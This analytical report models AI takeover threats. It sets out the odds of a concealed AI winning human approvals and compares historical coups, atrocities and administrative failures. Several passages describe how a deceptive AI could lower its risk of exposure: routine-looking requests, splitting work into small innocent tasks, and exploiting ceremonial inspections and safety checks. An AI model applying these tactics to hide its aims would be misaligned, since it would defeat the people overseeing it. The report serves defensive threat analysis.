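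The number of human steps in an AI takeover scenario is a poor measure of its difficulty. Twelve steps that all suit the people involved may be easier than a single step that would make a finance minister lose an election. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful for showing that twelve steps, each probable on its own, may not be probable together. But the analyst has to estimate each probability from knowledge of the people involved and work out what happens after each refusal.

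### When a refusal can end the plan

Bowen's persistent official can ask again after a refusal because nobody minds, but an AI with a hidden purpose would risk exposure each time somebody refused. Neither *pⁿ* nor the calculation for repeated tries includes this risk. The extension below adds it, and is this report's own calculation.

Suppose that each try at a step succeeds with chance *s*. If it fails, there is a chance *d* that the failure ends the whole plan. Otherwise the actor simply tries again, as often as it likes. On any try, then, the actor may succeed (*s*), fail in a way that ends the plan ((1−*s*)*d*) or fail harmlessly and be back where it started. The harmless failures change nothing, so the actor's chance of eventually clearing the step depends only on how likely success is compared with a failure that ends everything:

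*s* / (*s* + (1−*s*)*d*)

With *s* at 50 percent and *d* at 10 percent, a single step has a 0.5 / 0.55, or 91 percent, chance of clearing. The chance that a chain of twelve steps clears is that number raised to the twelfth power, or 32 percent. The table gives results for other values.

| Chance that one try succeeds | No failure ends the plan | 2% of failures end it | 10% of failures end it | 30% of failures end it |
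|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 79% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 100% | 14% | 0.05% | Almost 0 |

An actor needs twelve approvals and has a 50 percent chance of getting one each time it asks. If it can ask each person only once, it will get all twelve about once in 4,000 attempts. If it can keep asking and only 2 percent of refusals end the attempt, it succeeds 79 percent of the time. If 30 percent of refusals end the attempt, it almost always fails, even though people refuse just as often.

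For a persistent actor, the danger of exposure therefore matters more than the refusal rate. People could turn it down nine times out of ten and still not stop it if none of their refusals led to exposure. Refusals do matter once there is some danger, because the actor runs the risk again each time, which is why the bottom row of the table falls so steeply. The plan's chances depend roughly on the number of refusals multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends the plan, so an analyst who knows only the number of refusals can't say whether it would work.

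The chance *d* is the product of the chances that the person who refuses suspects something, that they tell somebody, and that whoever hears about it is able and willing to act. If half of those who refuse are suspicious, a fifth of those report it, and a fifth of the reports lead to a shutdown, *d* is 2 percent. In AI 2027, the last of these numbers is the low one, because the committee keeps using Agent-4 even after its exposure. Defenders who improve only the detection of suspicious requests, not the response, may hardly change *d*.

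This also explains why friction that only delays an honest builder can seriously endanger a dishonest one. A company that wants a data centre loses a few weeks when an insurer says no. For an AI that must hide why it needs the data centre, *d* depends on how odd the request looks. An insurer asked to cover an ordinary building has nothing to report, so *d* is close to zero at most of the twelve steps. It is higher where the implementer would see what the building is really for, as the technicians might.

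The formula assumes the actor has unlimited time, and a deadline changes the result greatly. Suppose again that each try has a 50 percent chance of success and that no failure is fatal. With two tries per step, the actor gets through all twelve steps only 3 percent of the time. This rises to 20 percent with three tries and 68 percent with five. Refusals alone can therefore stop an actor that has to hurry or has few people to ask.

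### Answers that depend on each other

Each of these calculations assumes that the answers are statistically independent. In practice they often aren't, so the result can be too high or too low.

Repeated tries at the same step usually help less than expected. Five banks may all refuse a loan because they use the same credit agency or follow the same rule about unknown customers, in which case the fifth application is no more likely to succeed than the first. Suppose an actor needs 70 clearances, each with a 90 percent chance of being granted, and half of all refusals would recur however often the actor asked. Unlimited retries can then raise the chance of getting each clearance only to 95 percent, and the chance of getting all 70 to about 3 percent. If second tries were independent of the first, a single retry at each step would raise the chance of getting all 70 to 49 percent. An analyst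 should therefore ask why a request would fail before assuming that persistence will help much.

Dependence between different steps tends to help the plan. If the planning committee, the water company and the building inspector all follow the mayor's lead, they will mostly agree together or refuse together. If everyone always follows the mayor and each approval has a 90 percent chance, the whole chain also has a 90 percent chance, whether it has 12 links or 70. Similarly, if many organizations already trust an AI, its reputation would raise the chance of every approval at once, and a scandal would lower them all. For such an AI, the analyst should estimate the chance that it keeps its reputation, because multiplying separate chances would make the plan look much too hard.

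The risk of exposure probably rises with each refusal. One odd request means little, but an investigator who sees three may notice a pattern. If each refusal carried a constant 2 percent chance of exposure, an actor would avoid exposure through twelve refusals 78 percent of the time. If the chance began at 2 percent and rose by two points with each refusal, that figure would fall to 18 percent. The risk rises this way only if the same investigator learns of the refusals. A landowner in one country and a chip supplier in another have no reason to share information, and neither do two banks that must keep their customers' affairs confidential. In such cases the risk per refusal stays roughly constant, and the 18 percent figure doesn't apply.

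### Instructions that change on the way down

People who approve a plan may not carry it out as the planner wanted. The clearance model misses this control loss because it has only two outcomes at each point. World Airways, for example, agreed to a hiring plan, then weakened it. Miernyk also describes a task force of young EDA staff who were supposed to speed up the Oakland work, while officials at the agency's Washington headquarters apparently didn't share their urgency.

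The economist Oliver Williamson made this loss central to his theory of why companies don't grow for ever. He argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that a manager can supervise only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more levels, and some of what the top managers want is lost at each one. The losses multiply just as the clearances do. After five levels, 59 percent of the intent is left if 90 percent survives each level, and 95 percent is left if 99 percent survives each level.

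Suppose each manager instructs five people. Five levels below the top, there are 3,125 workers, who on average carry out 59 percent of what the top intended. If each manager could instruct ten people, four levels would reach 10,000 workers, who would carry out 66 percent. A system that could talk to every worker directly would lose only 10 percent. AI 2027 describes something close to this when Agent-5 guides its builders through their phones, and this is one of the better reasons to think that an AI would have less trouble with large organizations than a human boss has. The advantage applies only inside an organization that the AI already runs. An AI that needs a permit from a ministry still has to go through the ministry's own levels.

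These percentages share the weakness that Alexander found in the clearance model, because nobody has measured how much of the original intent is lost at each level of management. They also shouldn't be used in the chain as chances of success. If cleaners do 59 percent of what head office wants, the building is a bit dirty, but a chip factory that followed 59 percent of its instructions would produce nothing that works. The loss also depends on supervision. In some economic models, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit a firm's size as long as workers can't tell when they're being checked. Software can make random checks with very little effort where the work leaves a digital trace, but it can't easily check whether a foreman has explained the job properly.

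Secrecy makes control loss worse. A manager who knows why a job matters can correct a bad instruction or fill in what it left out. An AI that hid its purpose would have to do without this help or give a false purpose, which people would then sensibly adjust the work to suit. For example, a contractor who thinks a building is an ordinary warehouse may save money by leaving out the backup generators. The AI could send more detailed instructions and check the work more often, but insisting on hospital-grade backup power for a warehouse could make the contractor suspicious.

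## Predicting what staff and contractors do with instructions

A planner who has somebody's agreement still doesn't know what that person will do. A council officer may approve a permit and then leave it in a tray for two months, and a builder may put up something slightly different from the drawings. Some people do this because they object to the instruction, but researchers have found many reasons that are more ordinary.

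### Overloaded officials

Teachers, police officers and welfare workers carry out government policy face to face with the people it affects. Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-level Bureaucracy*, which gave these workers their name, compares them with a drill sergeant, who can get recruits to march in step without knowing anything about them. Street-level bureaucrats are supposed to judge each case individually, but they have so many cases that they must handle people in bulk.

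They cope partly by limiting access and demand, the subject of Lipsky's chapter *Rationing Services*. For example, they may make people queue, or not tell them what they could apply for. They also simplify the work by sorting people into a few familiar types and treating everyone in each type alike. Some quietly lower their aims. Lipsky describes a teacher who gives up on helping every child to read and decides that some are slow, although neither the children's potential nor the teacher's ability has changed.

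Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky traced this discretion to the dilemmas of the job rather than the workers' own values. An overloaded official may treat a project well if somebody makes it easy to deal with, whereas an official who dislikes the project will treat it badly even in a quiet week. An AI could send complete, tidy applications that need little thought, but sending fifty at once would add to the load, and the officials would probably ration their time more strictly.

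Overload delays a plan, but it may also stop anyone from noticing it. An official with four hundred files looks at each one just long enough to decide what type it is. Strange requests take longer because they fit no type, while ordinary-looking ones go through with hardly a glance.

*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* sides with Lipsky against some commentators who believe that managers have since ended front-line discretion with procedures, budgets and surveillance. It credits the lasting success of his book partly to his foresight. Procedures can stop a clerk from approving whatever she likes, but they don't give her more time, and she still has to decide which procedure applies to an odd case.

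### Conflict and ambiguity

In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland sorted policies by how much conflict they cause and how ambiguous they are. This gives four cells, and the outcome depends on something different in each. Matland designed the grid for government policies, but it can also sort instructions inside a company. The table gives one example for each cell, all of them instructions from an AI that manages the data centre in the earlier example.

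| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | "Order forty more server racks of the same model." Matland calls this *administrative*. Staff will do it if they have the time and money. | "Cut the night shift from six technicians to three." This is *political*. Everybody understands it, and the more powerful side wins. |
| **Ambiguous** | "Find ways to use less cooling water." This is *experimental*. The result depends on who takes an interest and what they try. | "Be a better neighbour to the village." This is *symbolic*. The result depends on who joins forces locally, and may be no more than a newsletter. |

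The order for server racks will almost certainly be carried out. The night shift will shrink only if the company's managers support the AI and the technicians can't stop them. According to a 2016 study of Greek higher education quoted in *Political Implementation*, when conflict is high, political power determines the outcome if the goal is clear, and the strength of local coalitions shapes it if the goal is ambiguous.

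An AI can remove much of the ambiguity by writing more detailed instructions and answering questions at any hour. That would help with the cooling water. But people often accept a vague instruction only because each of them can read it differently, so removing the ambiguity might make matters worse in the village. World Airways, for instance, accepted a hiring plan in Oakland but no penalties for missing it. A clearer demand would have turned a symbolic agreement into a political fight, which the airline could have won by walking away.

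The grid predicts that people will reliably carry out instructions to buy chips, rent space or pay invoices, because these are clear and uncontroversial. In a takeover scenario, a hidden AI would therefore have good reason to keep its requests this routine. That would be much harder for a step like persuading generals to take humans out of the loop, which is controversial however the AI words it. Hiding its purpose would also make its instructions more ambiguous. The grid contains no probabilities, so an analyst can use it to rank the steps by difficulty but not to quantify that difficulty.

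### Policies that exist on paper

An instruction can also fail while appearing to succeed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt policies, departments and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. This brings trust and money whether or not the procedures help with the work. The procedures often get in the way and sometimes contradict one another, so the organization keeps them on paper and lets people work differently, a practice called decoupling.

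Several habits keep an organization's formal rules separate from its actual work. Managers delegate work to professionals and don't watch them closely. They set vague goals and avoid collecting figures that would show whether the work succeeds. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Everyone assumes everyone else is acting competently and in good faith, and inspections become ceremonial because a serious one would suggest distrust and might find problems. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept an organization's credentials at face value.

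Meyer and Rowan didn't think a gap between official rules and actual practice was necessarily fraudulent or harmful. Committed staff often keep work going by solving problems informally, in ways the rules don't allow. An AI that enforced every line of the staff handbook might therefore get worse results than a manager who overlooked such violations.

Decoupling should be weakest where customers can easily judge the product. A chip supplier's customers will notice if it doesn't deliver the chips it promised, but nobody can quickly tell whether a council's environmental policy has improved the environment. In the data centre example, the analyst should expect more decoupling among the bodies that give permission than among those that deliver goods. Decoupling can also help the AI. A building inspection that is mostly ceremony is less likely to reveal anything unusual about the building, and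 an AI company's own safety checks can become ceremonial in the same way.

### Share buybacks and other promises

Researchers have measured decoupling in American companies' share buybacks. The board approves a plan to buy back a certain number of shares, the company announces it, and the share price usually rises. In the late 1980s, such plans were a good way to show impatient investors that managers weren't wasting their money.

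Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized companies that adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac followed the plans for five years and found that companies bought an average of 9 percent of the shares available under a plan each year.

Companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, for example through longer tenure or having joined before most of the directors. They also bought fewer when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had neglected their own plans, which suggests that people learn from each other what they can get away with. These effects were statistically clear but small. In the main model, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than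 average had a purchase rate only about 0.4 percentage points lower.

The 9 percent figure probably overstates the gap. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) cites an older estimate that programmes announced in the 1980s were on average 62.6 percent complete after 20 months. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though a yearly average over five years will be lower than a running total. Announcing a buyback also doesn't oblige a company to buy anything. The Illinois News Bureau describes a study of more than 7,600 programmes in which companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through, so some companies that didn't may have run short of money.

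Incentive plans for chief executives are a clearer case. Companies adopted these plans to tie pay to long-term performance, but Westphal and Zajac report that 54 percent of them never granted any shares. Their earlier *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) found that early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans, while later ones may have wanted to look respectable. An analyst should be similarly suspicious of any policy that companies adopted because the rest of their industry had.

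Similarly, companies with the same certificate for ISO 9000, an international standard for managing quality, can differ in how seriously they take the standard in their daily work. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of certified companies in China, found that companies followed the standard more closely when their customers cared about it, checked on them and seemed likely to punish lapses.

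### Reports of compliance

A principal that sees only records learns what compliance was reported, which may differ from what was done. Investors are in this position, and they have a strong financial reason to judge compliance correctly. Yet *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found from ten years of data on over 400 companies that the stock market could react well to incentive plans that the companies never carried out. Announcing a plan also delayed other, more substantial reforms. In the buyback study, companies with more shares held by pension funds, banks and other large investors carried out less of their plans, although such investors have the most staff to check.

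Reports that a task is done can be misleading, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people complete 80 percent of their tasks and always report it when they do. When they don't complete a task, they still report it as done three times out of four. The principal then receives reports of completion for 95 percent of the tasks, and 84 percent of those reports are true. If a plan needs twelve tasks and the principal has a favourable report for each, the chance that all twelve reports are true is only 13 percent.

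An AI could do much better than a human manager by comparing far more data. For every task and every day, it could check a maintenance log against the machines' electricity use, or a delivery note against photographs and the driver's route. Suppose each false report in the example faces three independent checks, each of which catches half of the false reports that reach it. About 98 percent of the remaining reports would be true, and the chance that all twelve are true would rise to 76 percent. The checks have to be independent, because three databases that all copy the same foreman's form are no more reliable than the form.

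Some evidence suggests that better records change what people do. At the end of 2003, American regulators began to require companies to publish how many of their own shares they had bought each month. Simkovic tracked 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004 and found that they were on average 80.3 percent complete after 20 months, up from the older estimate of 62.6 percent. Part of the increase may have other causes, because the older figure was inferred from changes in the number of shares, and more than a decade separates the two groups. But the result is plausible, because buying shares leaves a trail of trades and payments, which is harder to fake than a log that employees fill in about themselves.

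Closer checking can also lead people to follow a policy without achieving what the principal wanted. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish *policy-practice* decoupling, in which people don't follow the policy, from *means-ends* decoupling, in which they follow it but it doesn't produce the intended result. They consider means-ends decoupling the more common and more serious problem today. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes how monitoring pushes organizations from the first kind towards the second. Under pressure, they put real effort into policies they had first adopted for show, and may still miss the goal. When the British police introduced part-time working, for instance, the number of part-time posts rose only slightly.

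An AI that checked every maintenance record might find that technicians had done every job on time, while the machines kept breaking down because the schedule was wrong. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, so the AI would have to look at the breakdowns themselves. Results are easy enough to check with machines, but much harder when the goal is to win a minister's trust or to be ready for an emergency that hasn't happened yet. According to Bromley and Powell, organizations that try to monitor such work grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main goals. An AI with excellent data could cause the same problems by making its staff spend their time producing evidence.

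### Workers managed by software

Many people already take instructions from software. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on employers who use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline their workers. The workers often resisted. Some ignored the software's recommendations, manipulated the data it collected, or negotiated privately with clients about their ratings. Others organized online or took legal action.

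A newer field study, Lindsey Cameron's *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), suggests that gaming the software harms the employer less than one might expect. Cameron studied ride-hailing for seven years. Some drivers generally followed the app's suggestions, while others manipulated the information they gave it. Both groups felt skilful and free to choose, and kept working willingly. The drivers who outwitted the app still carried passengers, which was what the company needed from them.

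An AI planner should expect much the same of people in ordinary jobs. They would find the weak points in its measurements and do somewhat less, or something slightly different, without stopping the operation. Collective action is more dangerous to the planner because it takes many workers away at once and makes them share what they know. The evidence from ride-hailing comes from people who knew roughly what their work was for and had no moral objection to it, so it doesn't show what drivers would do if they learned that the company meant harm.

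### Contractors

A manager can keep giving employees new instructions, but contractors have agreed only to what their contract describes, and no contract describes everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. That right normally belongs to the owner of the asset involved. If the ground under an AI's data centre turns out to be softer than expected, the builder who owns the only suitable crane can ask for more money, and the AI can either pay or start again with somebody else.

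An AI could reduce such surprises by drafting contracts very carefully, but it would still have to foresee problems such as soft ground. It would also have to prove to a court or an arbitrator that the builder had broken the agreement, which is difficult for terms as vague as "good workmanship". Builders have more reason to behave well when they depend on the same customer for their next contract, but an AI that kept changing names to stay hidden would lose this advantage.

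Subcontracting puts more people between the planner and the work. The builder hires an electrical firm, the firm hires two electricians for a week, and the AI may never learn their names. The AI loses some control at each handover. If the wiring is bad, the AI can complain only to the builder, who will blame the electrical firm.

The work can also consist of tasks so small that nobody doing them can see what they add up to, as on the marketplaces where AI agents post errands for people. People are then less likely to refuse on principle, because labeling photographs, soldering one circuit board or signing for a parcel gives them nothing to object to. Small tasks also lower *d*, the chance in the earlier calculation that a refusal ends the plan, because anyone who does refuse has little to report.

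Dividing work into small tasks doesn't prevent poor workmanship and may encourage it, because someone who sees only one part can't warn anybody that it won't fit the next. If a plan consists of a hundred small jobs, each with a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault is 63 percent. The planner can test each part before using it, but testing physical parts usually takes people too.

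Somebody also has to assemble the parts, install the machines and find out why they don't work. These people are far fewer than the hundred who made the parts, and they see much more of the plan. When a takeover scenario relies on many small, innocent jobs, the analyst should ask who would do the assembly and whether a machine could replace them. Until one can, those few people are the most likely to understand what they are building and refuse to finish it.

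## Comparing with orders that failed and orders that were carried out

An analyst who expects people to refuse at the last moment can cite Berlin in 1920, where clerks and bank officials helped bring down a military coup within five days, and one who expects obedience can cite the Holocaust. To avoid choosing cases that fit a conclusion, the analyst should ask the same questions about every case: who gave the order, which implementers it depended on, what they did and why. The set of cases also has to include harmful orders that people carried out, which are easy to overlook because obedience seldom makes news until an inquiry starts years later.

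Comparisons within one case are usually more informative than comparisons between countries or centuries. If four of ten officers refuse the same order, the difference in their responses must come from the officers themselves or from what each had to do, because all ten have the same leader and laws.

### Berlin, 1920

In early 1920 the German government was disbanding the Free Corps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers, because the Allies insisted on a smaller German army. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, decided to overthrow the government. On 13 March a naval brigade marched into Berlin on his orders, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, proclaimed himself chancellor.

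The first refusals helped Kapp. When the defence minister asked his generals to stop the brigade, all but one advised against it, as the senior civil servant Arnold Brecht recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966). President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers then left the city. Brecht stayed behind and put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat, because he remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. A man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer and had sworn an oath to the constitution, and he walked out with the stamps.

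Kapp also needed money. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused his request for ten million marks because it lacked an authorized signature, according to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*. All the undersecretaries in the ministries had refused to sign, and the cashier rejected Kapp's own signature as worthless, although his troops held the capital. Kapp's government then told its representatives to take the money by force, but they declined to become "official bank robbers", in the words of the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Kapp's daughter, who was supposed to draft his manifesto, found neither a typist nor a typewriter at the Chancellery, so the manifesto missed the Sunday papers.

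The Social Democrats in Ebert's government called a general strike, and the trade unions led it. When troops occupied two pro-government newspapers on 14 March, every printer in Berlin walked out within an hour. Trams, buses and trains stopped, and the city lost its gas and electricity. Kapp's government threatened pickets with death, but he and Lüttwitz were unwilling to turn the army on Berliners and could no longer rely on it. The security police demanded that Kapp resign, a battalion mutinied, and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

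The refusals all happened in the same week, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Brecht gives equal credit to the workers, to senior officials and to the shallowness of the venture. But he had reason to think well of his fellow officials, and many in the eastern provinces fell in line behind Kapp. Several army units waited to see who would win. Bowen's bandwagon effect can work against a coup when people are waiting like this, because each refusal they hear about makes them more likely to refuse too, so the early refusals at the bank and the ministries probably had a disproportionate effect.

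Brecht also compares 1920 with the governments of Franz von Papen and Adolf Hitler twelve years later. Kapp had acted against the constitutional president, whereas the constitutional president appointed Papen and Hitler. Most ministerial officials supported the president both times. If Brecht is right, the resistance of 1920 came less from hostility to dictatorship than from loyalty to whoever was lawfully president, and that loyalty offered no protection once the president had appointed a would-be dictator.

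### Seoul, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police set out for the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep its members from voting. At 01:02 all 190 members present voted to end it, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

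Most of the table below comes from Won (2025), *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, which describes how officers and officials responded that night. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) gives the special forces commander's reason, and Financial News (2025) gives the police chief's. The last row comes from court testimony reported in The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*.

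| Who | Instruction | Response | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel controlling Seoul's airspace | Let the troops' helicopters through | Refused three times | Nobody clearly explained the purpose of the flight |
| Legal office of the counterintelligence command | Seize the election commission's servers | All seven members objected | Nobody had specified a crime |
| Legal director of the Army's 1st Corps | Set up a joint situation room with the police | Called the order illegal, and the corps sent no troops | The declaration was unconstitutional |
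| Special forces commander | Send troops to the Assembly, then drag lawmakers out | Did only the first | The second was "clearly illegal" |
| National police chief | Send police to the Assembly, then arrest lawmakers | Did only the first | The arrests were "not right" |
| Deputy head of the intelligence service | Help with the arrests | Did not help | The order made no sense |
| Seoul police | Close the Assembly | Closed it | A colleague with legal training said the proclamation had legal effect |

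The special forces commander and the police chief each carried out a first order that resembled ordinary work, since soldiers often deploy and police often close off buildings. Neither carried out a second order that didn't resemble ordinary work. The Seoul police had doubts about even the first order until someone with legal training resolved them.

The airspace colonel's refusals may have been the most useful, though they were the least dramatic. He asked a routine question about what the flight was for and did not get a clear answer. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, so they reached the Assembly at 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote. Without him, the soldiers would have had about two hours before the vote.

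Motives are harder to establish. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that the defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, but prosecutors disagree about one of the best-known officers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to remove lawmakers and told units to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge. One special prosecutor regarded this as passivity or refusal and did not charge him. A second team indicted him in August 2026 for his part in the insurrection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* explains that the second team thinks relaying the first order is enough for the charge, and that it dates his instruction to wait to around 1 a.m., close to the time of the vote. Cho's lawyers say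 he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive. If an officer stalls until the outcome is clear, the delay can later be read as either resistance or complicity, so an analyst shouldn't count every delay as a refusal on principle.

Thousands of people also blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls, many of them filming. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, it said that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police", as translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The court did not consider Yoon's violations any less serious just because others had frustrated them. The vote might still have failed to end martial law. In 1952 another South Korean president ignored an Assembly resolution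 to lift it, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

The account from GIGA (2025), a German institute for area studies, is less reassuring than the court's phrase. Yoon had put loyal officers in important commands, and significant parts of the deployed units obeyed him. Troops secured the election commission's buildings, took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems. They removed no servers, and a lawmaker in The Korea Times (2024) credits this to soldiers' passive resistance. GIGA thinks a "less amateurish attempt" might have made Yoon an elected dictator.

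Yoon also had orders carried out before and after that night. Around October 2024, according to prosecutors, he had the military secretly send drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The drones flew, and in December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for it (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*). A drone crew could easily have taken the secret mission for ordinary military work. After parliament impeached him, hundreds of presidential security agents shielded him from arrest until mid-January. The Supreme Court later upheld his conviction for using them to resist the law (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The agents, whose job was to protect him, knew about the warrant and obeyed him even though the obstruction was visibly illegal.

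### False harvests in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to turn China into an industrial power within years. Farmers had to join huge communes, and many had to leave the fields to make steel. Provincial party secretaries and local officials, known as cadres, were responsible for the results. They won praise for reporting record harvests and risked being branded rightists for reporting ordinary ones, so they competed to exaggerate. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million.

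The state then claimed its share as if the reported grain existed. In 1959 the harvest fell to roughly 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 67 million, more than the year before, and kept exporting grain. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people with similar views, which gave cadres another reason to lie. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, with many near 30 million.

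Mao didn't get his abundant harvests, and much of the steel was useless. By the standards of implementation research, the order failed because of severe control loss and the kind of decoupling in which officials report results they haven't achieved. But cadres who couldn't increase the harvest could still confiscate grain. The intended benefit was lost as the order passed down the hierarchy, while most of the harm got through, so an analyst who subtracts control loss from a plan's danger would badly misjudge this case.

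The same could happen to an AI that ran an economy through frightened subordinates. It might catch false harvest reports by checking satellite images, which Mao's officials could not do. If it missed them, its plan could fail and still kill millions of people.

### Post Office staff and welfare officers

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran them responsible, and its own investigators and lawyers prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people across the UK were convicted on Horizon data, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, which Sir Wyn Williams published in July 2025. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

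Nobody ordered the staff to convict innocent people. An auditor recorded a shortfall, an investigator took a statement, a lawyer prepared a file and a Fujitsu employee vouched for the data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office held most of the evidence. Williams concluded that some senior staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office still maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

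The sub-postmasters did object, but for years only one at a time, and many remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and others recognized their own experience. The sub-postmasters formed an alliance, and 555 of them took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

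Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simpler calculation to claim money back from people on benefits. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no job, and the government would tell her to prove otherwise or repay. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

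Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes found in 2023 that the proposal put to cabinet left the warning out. Some front-line staff complained to managers, who carried on. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times against the method. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body in public, but the department didn't appeal and kept using the method on everybody else. Newspapers and a Senate committee also criticized the scheme that year, but it lasted until November 2019, when the government was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

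The Post Office wanted to defend its system and the Australian government wanted savings, so managers had reasons besides deference to a machine to ignore the objections. But most of the people who did the work saw only a number on a screen and a procedure to follow. An AI that supplied such numbers would not have to give anyone an order, and staff who would refuse to ruin an innocent person might still send that person a letter about a debt.

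### Policemen who could have stepped aside

On 13 July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, nearly 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, surrounded the Polish village of Józefów. Their orders were to send Jewish men of working age to a labour camp and to shoot the women, the children and the old. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs the massacre, mainly from interrogations in the 1960s. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly distressed and said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

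More men found ways out once the shooting began, for instance by hiding, missing on purpose or asking for other duties. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped. They had little to fear from a court, since no defendant in the post-war trials could document a case in which refusing to shoot unarmed civilians had brought severe punishment. Browning puts more weight on conformity as the reason most men kept shooting. A man who stepped out left his share of the killing to his comrades, and he could look like a coward or seem to reproach them. He also had only moments to decide.

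Later, auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, while the policemen more often cleared houses, guarded streets and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning thinks this division of labour made it much easier for the policemen to take part. The battalion helped to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and to deport another 45,000.

Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same interrogations for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought it right. Both books rely on what suspects said about themselves twenty years later. If Goldhagen is right, the battalion shows what people do when they share the aim of an order, and it is weaker evidence about contractors who have nothing against the victims. Even if he is right, offering the men a chance to stand aside did little to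 stop the killing.

### How often seizures of power succeed

Cases like these can suggest what makes people refuse, but an analyst can't use them to estimate how often refusal works. That requires a list compiled without a conclusion in mind. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois records 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54 percent for attempts alone and 41 percent when conspiracies are included.

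A second dataset, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), gives a similar result. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts in it, of which 245, or just under 50 percent, succeeded. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so Kapp's would count as a failure. In August 2026 they announced substantial revisions, so the exact figure may change.

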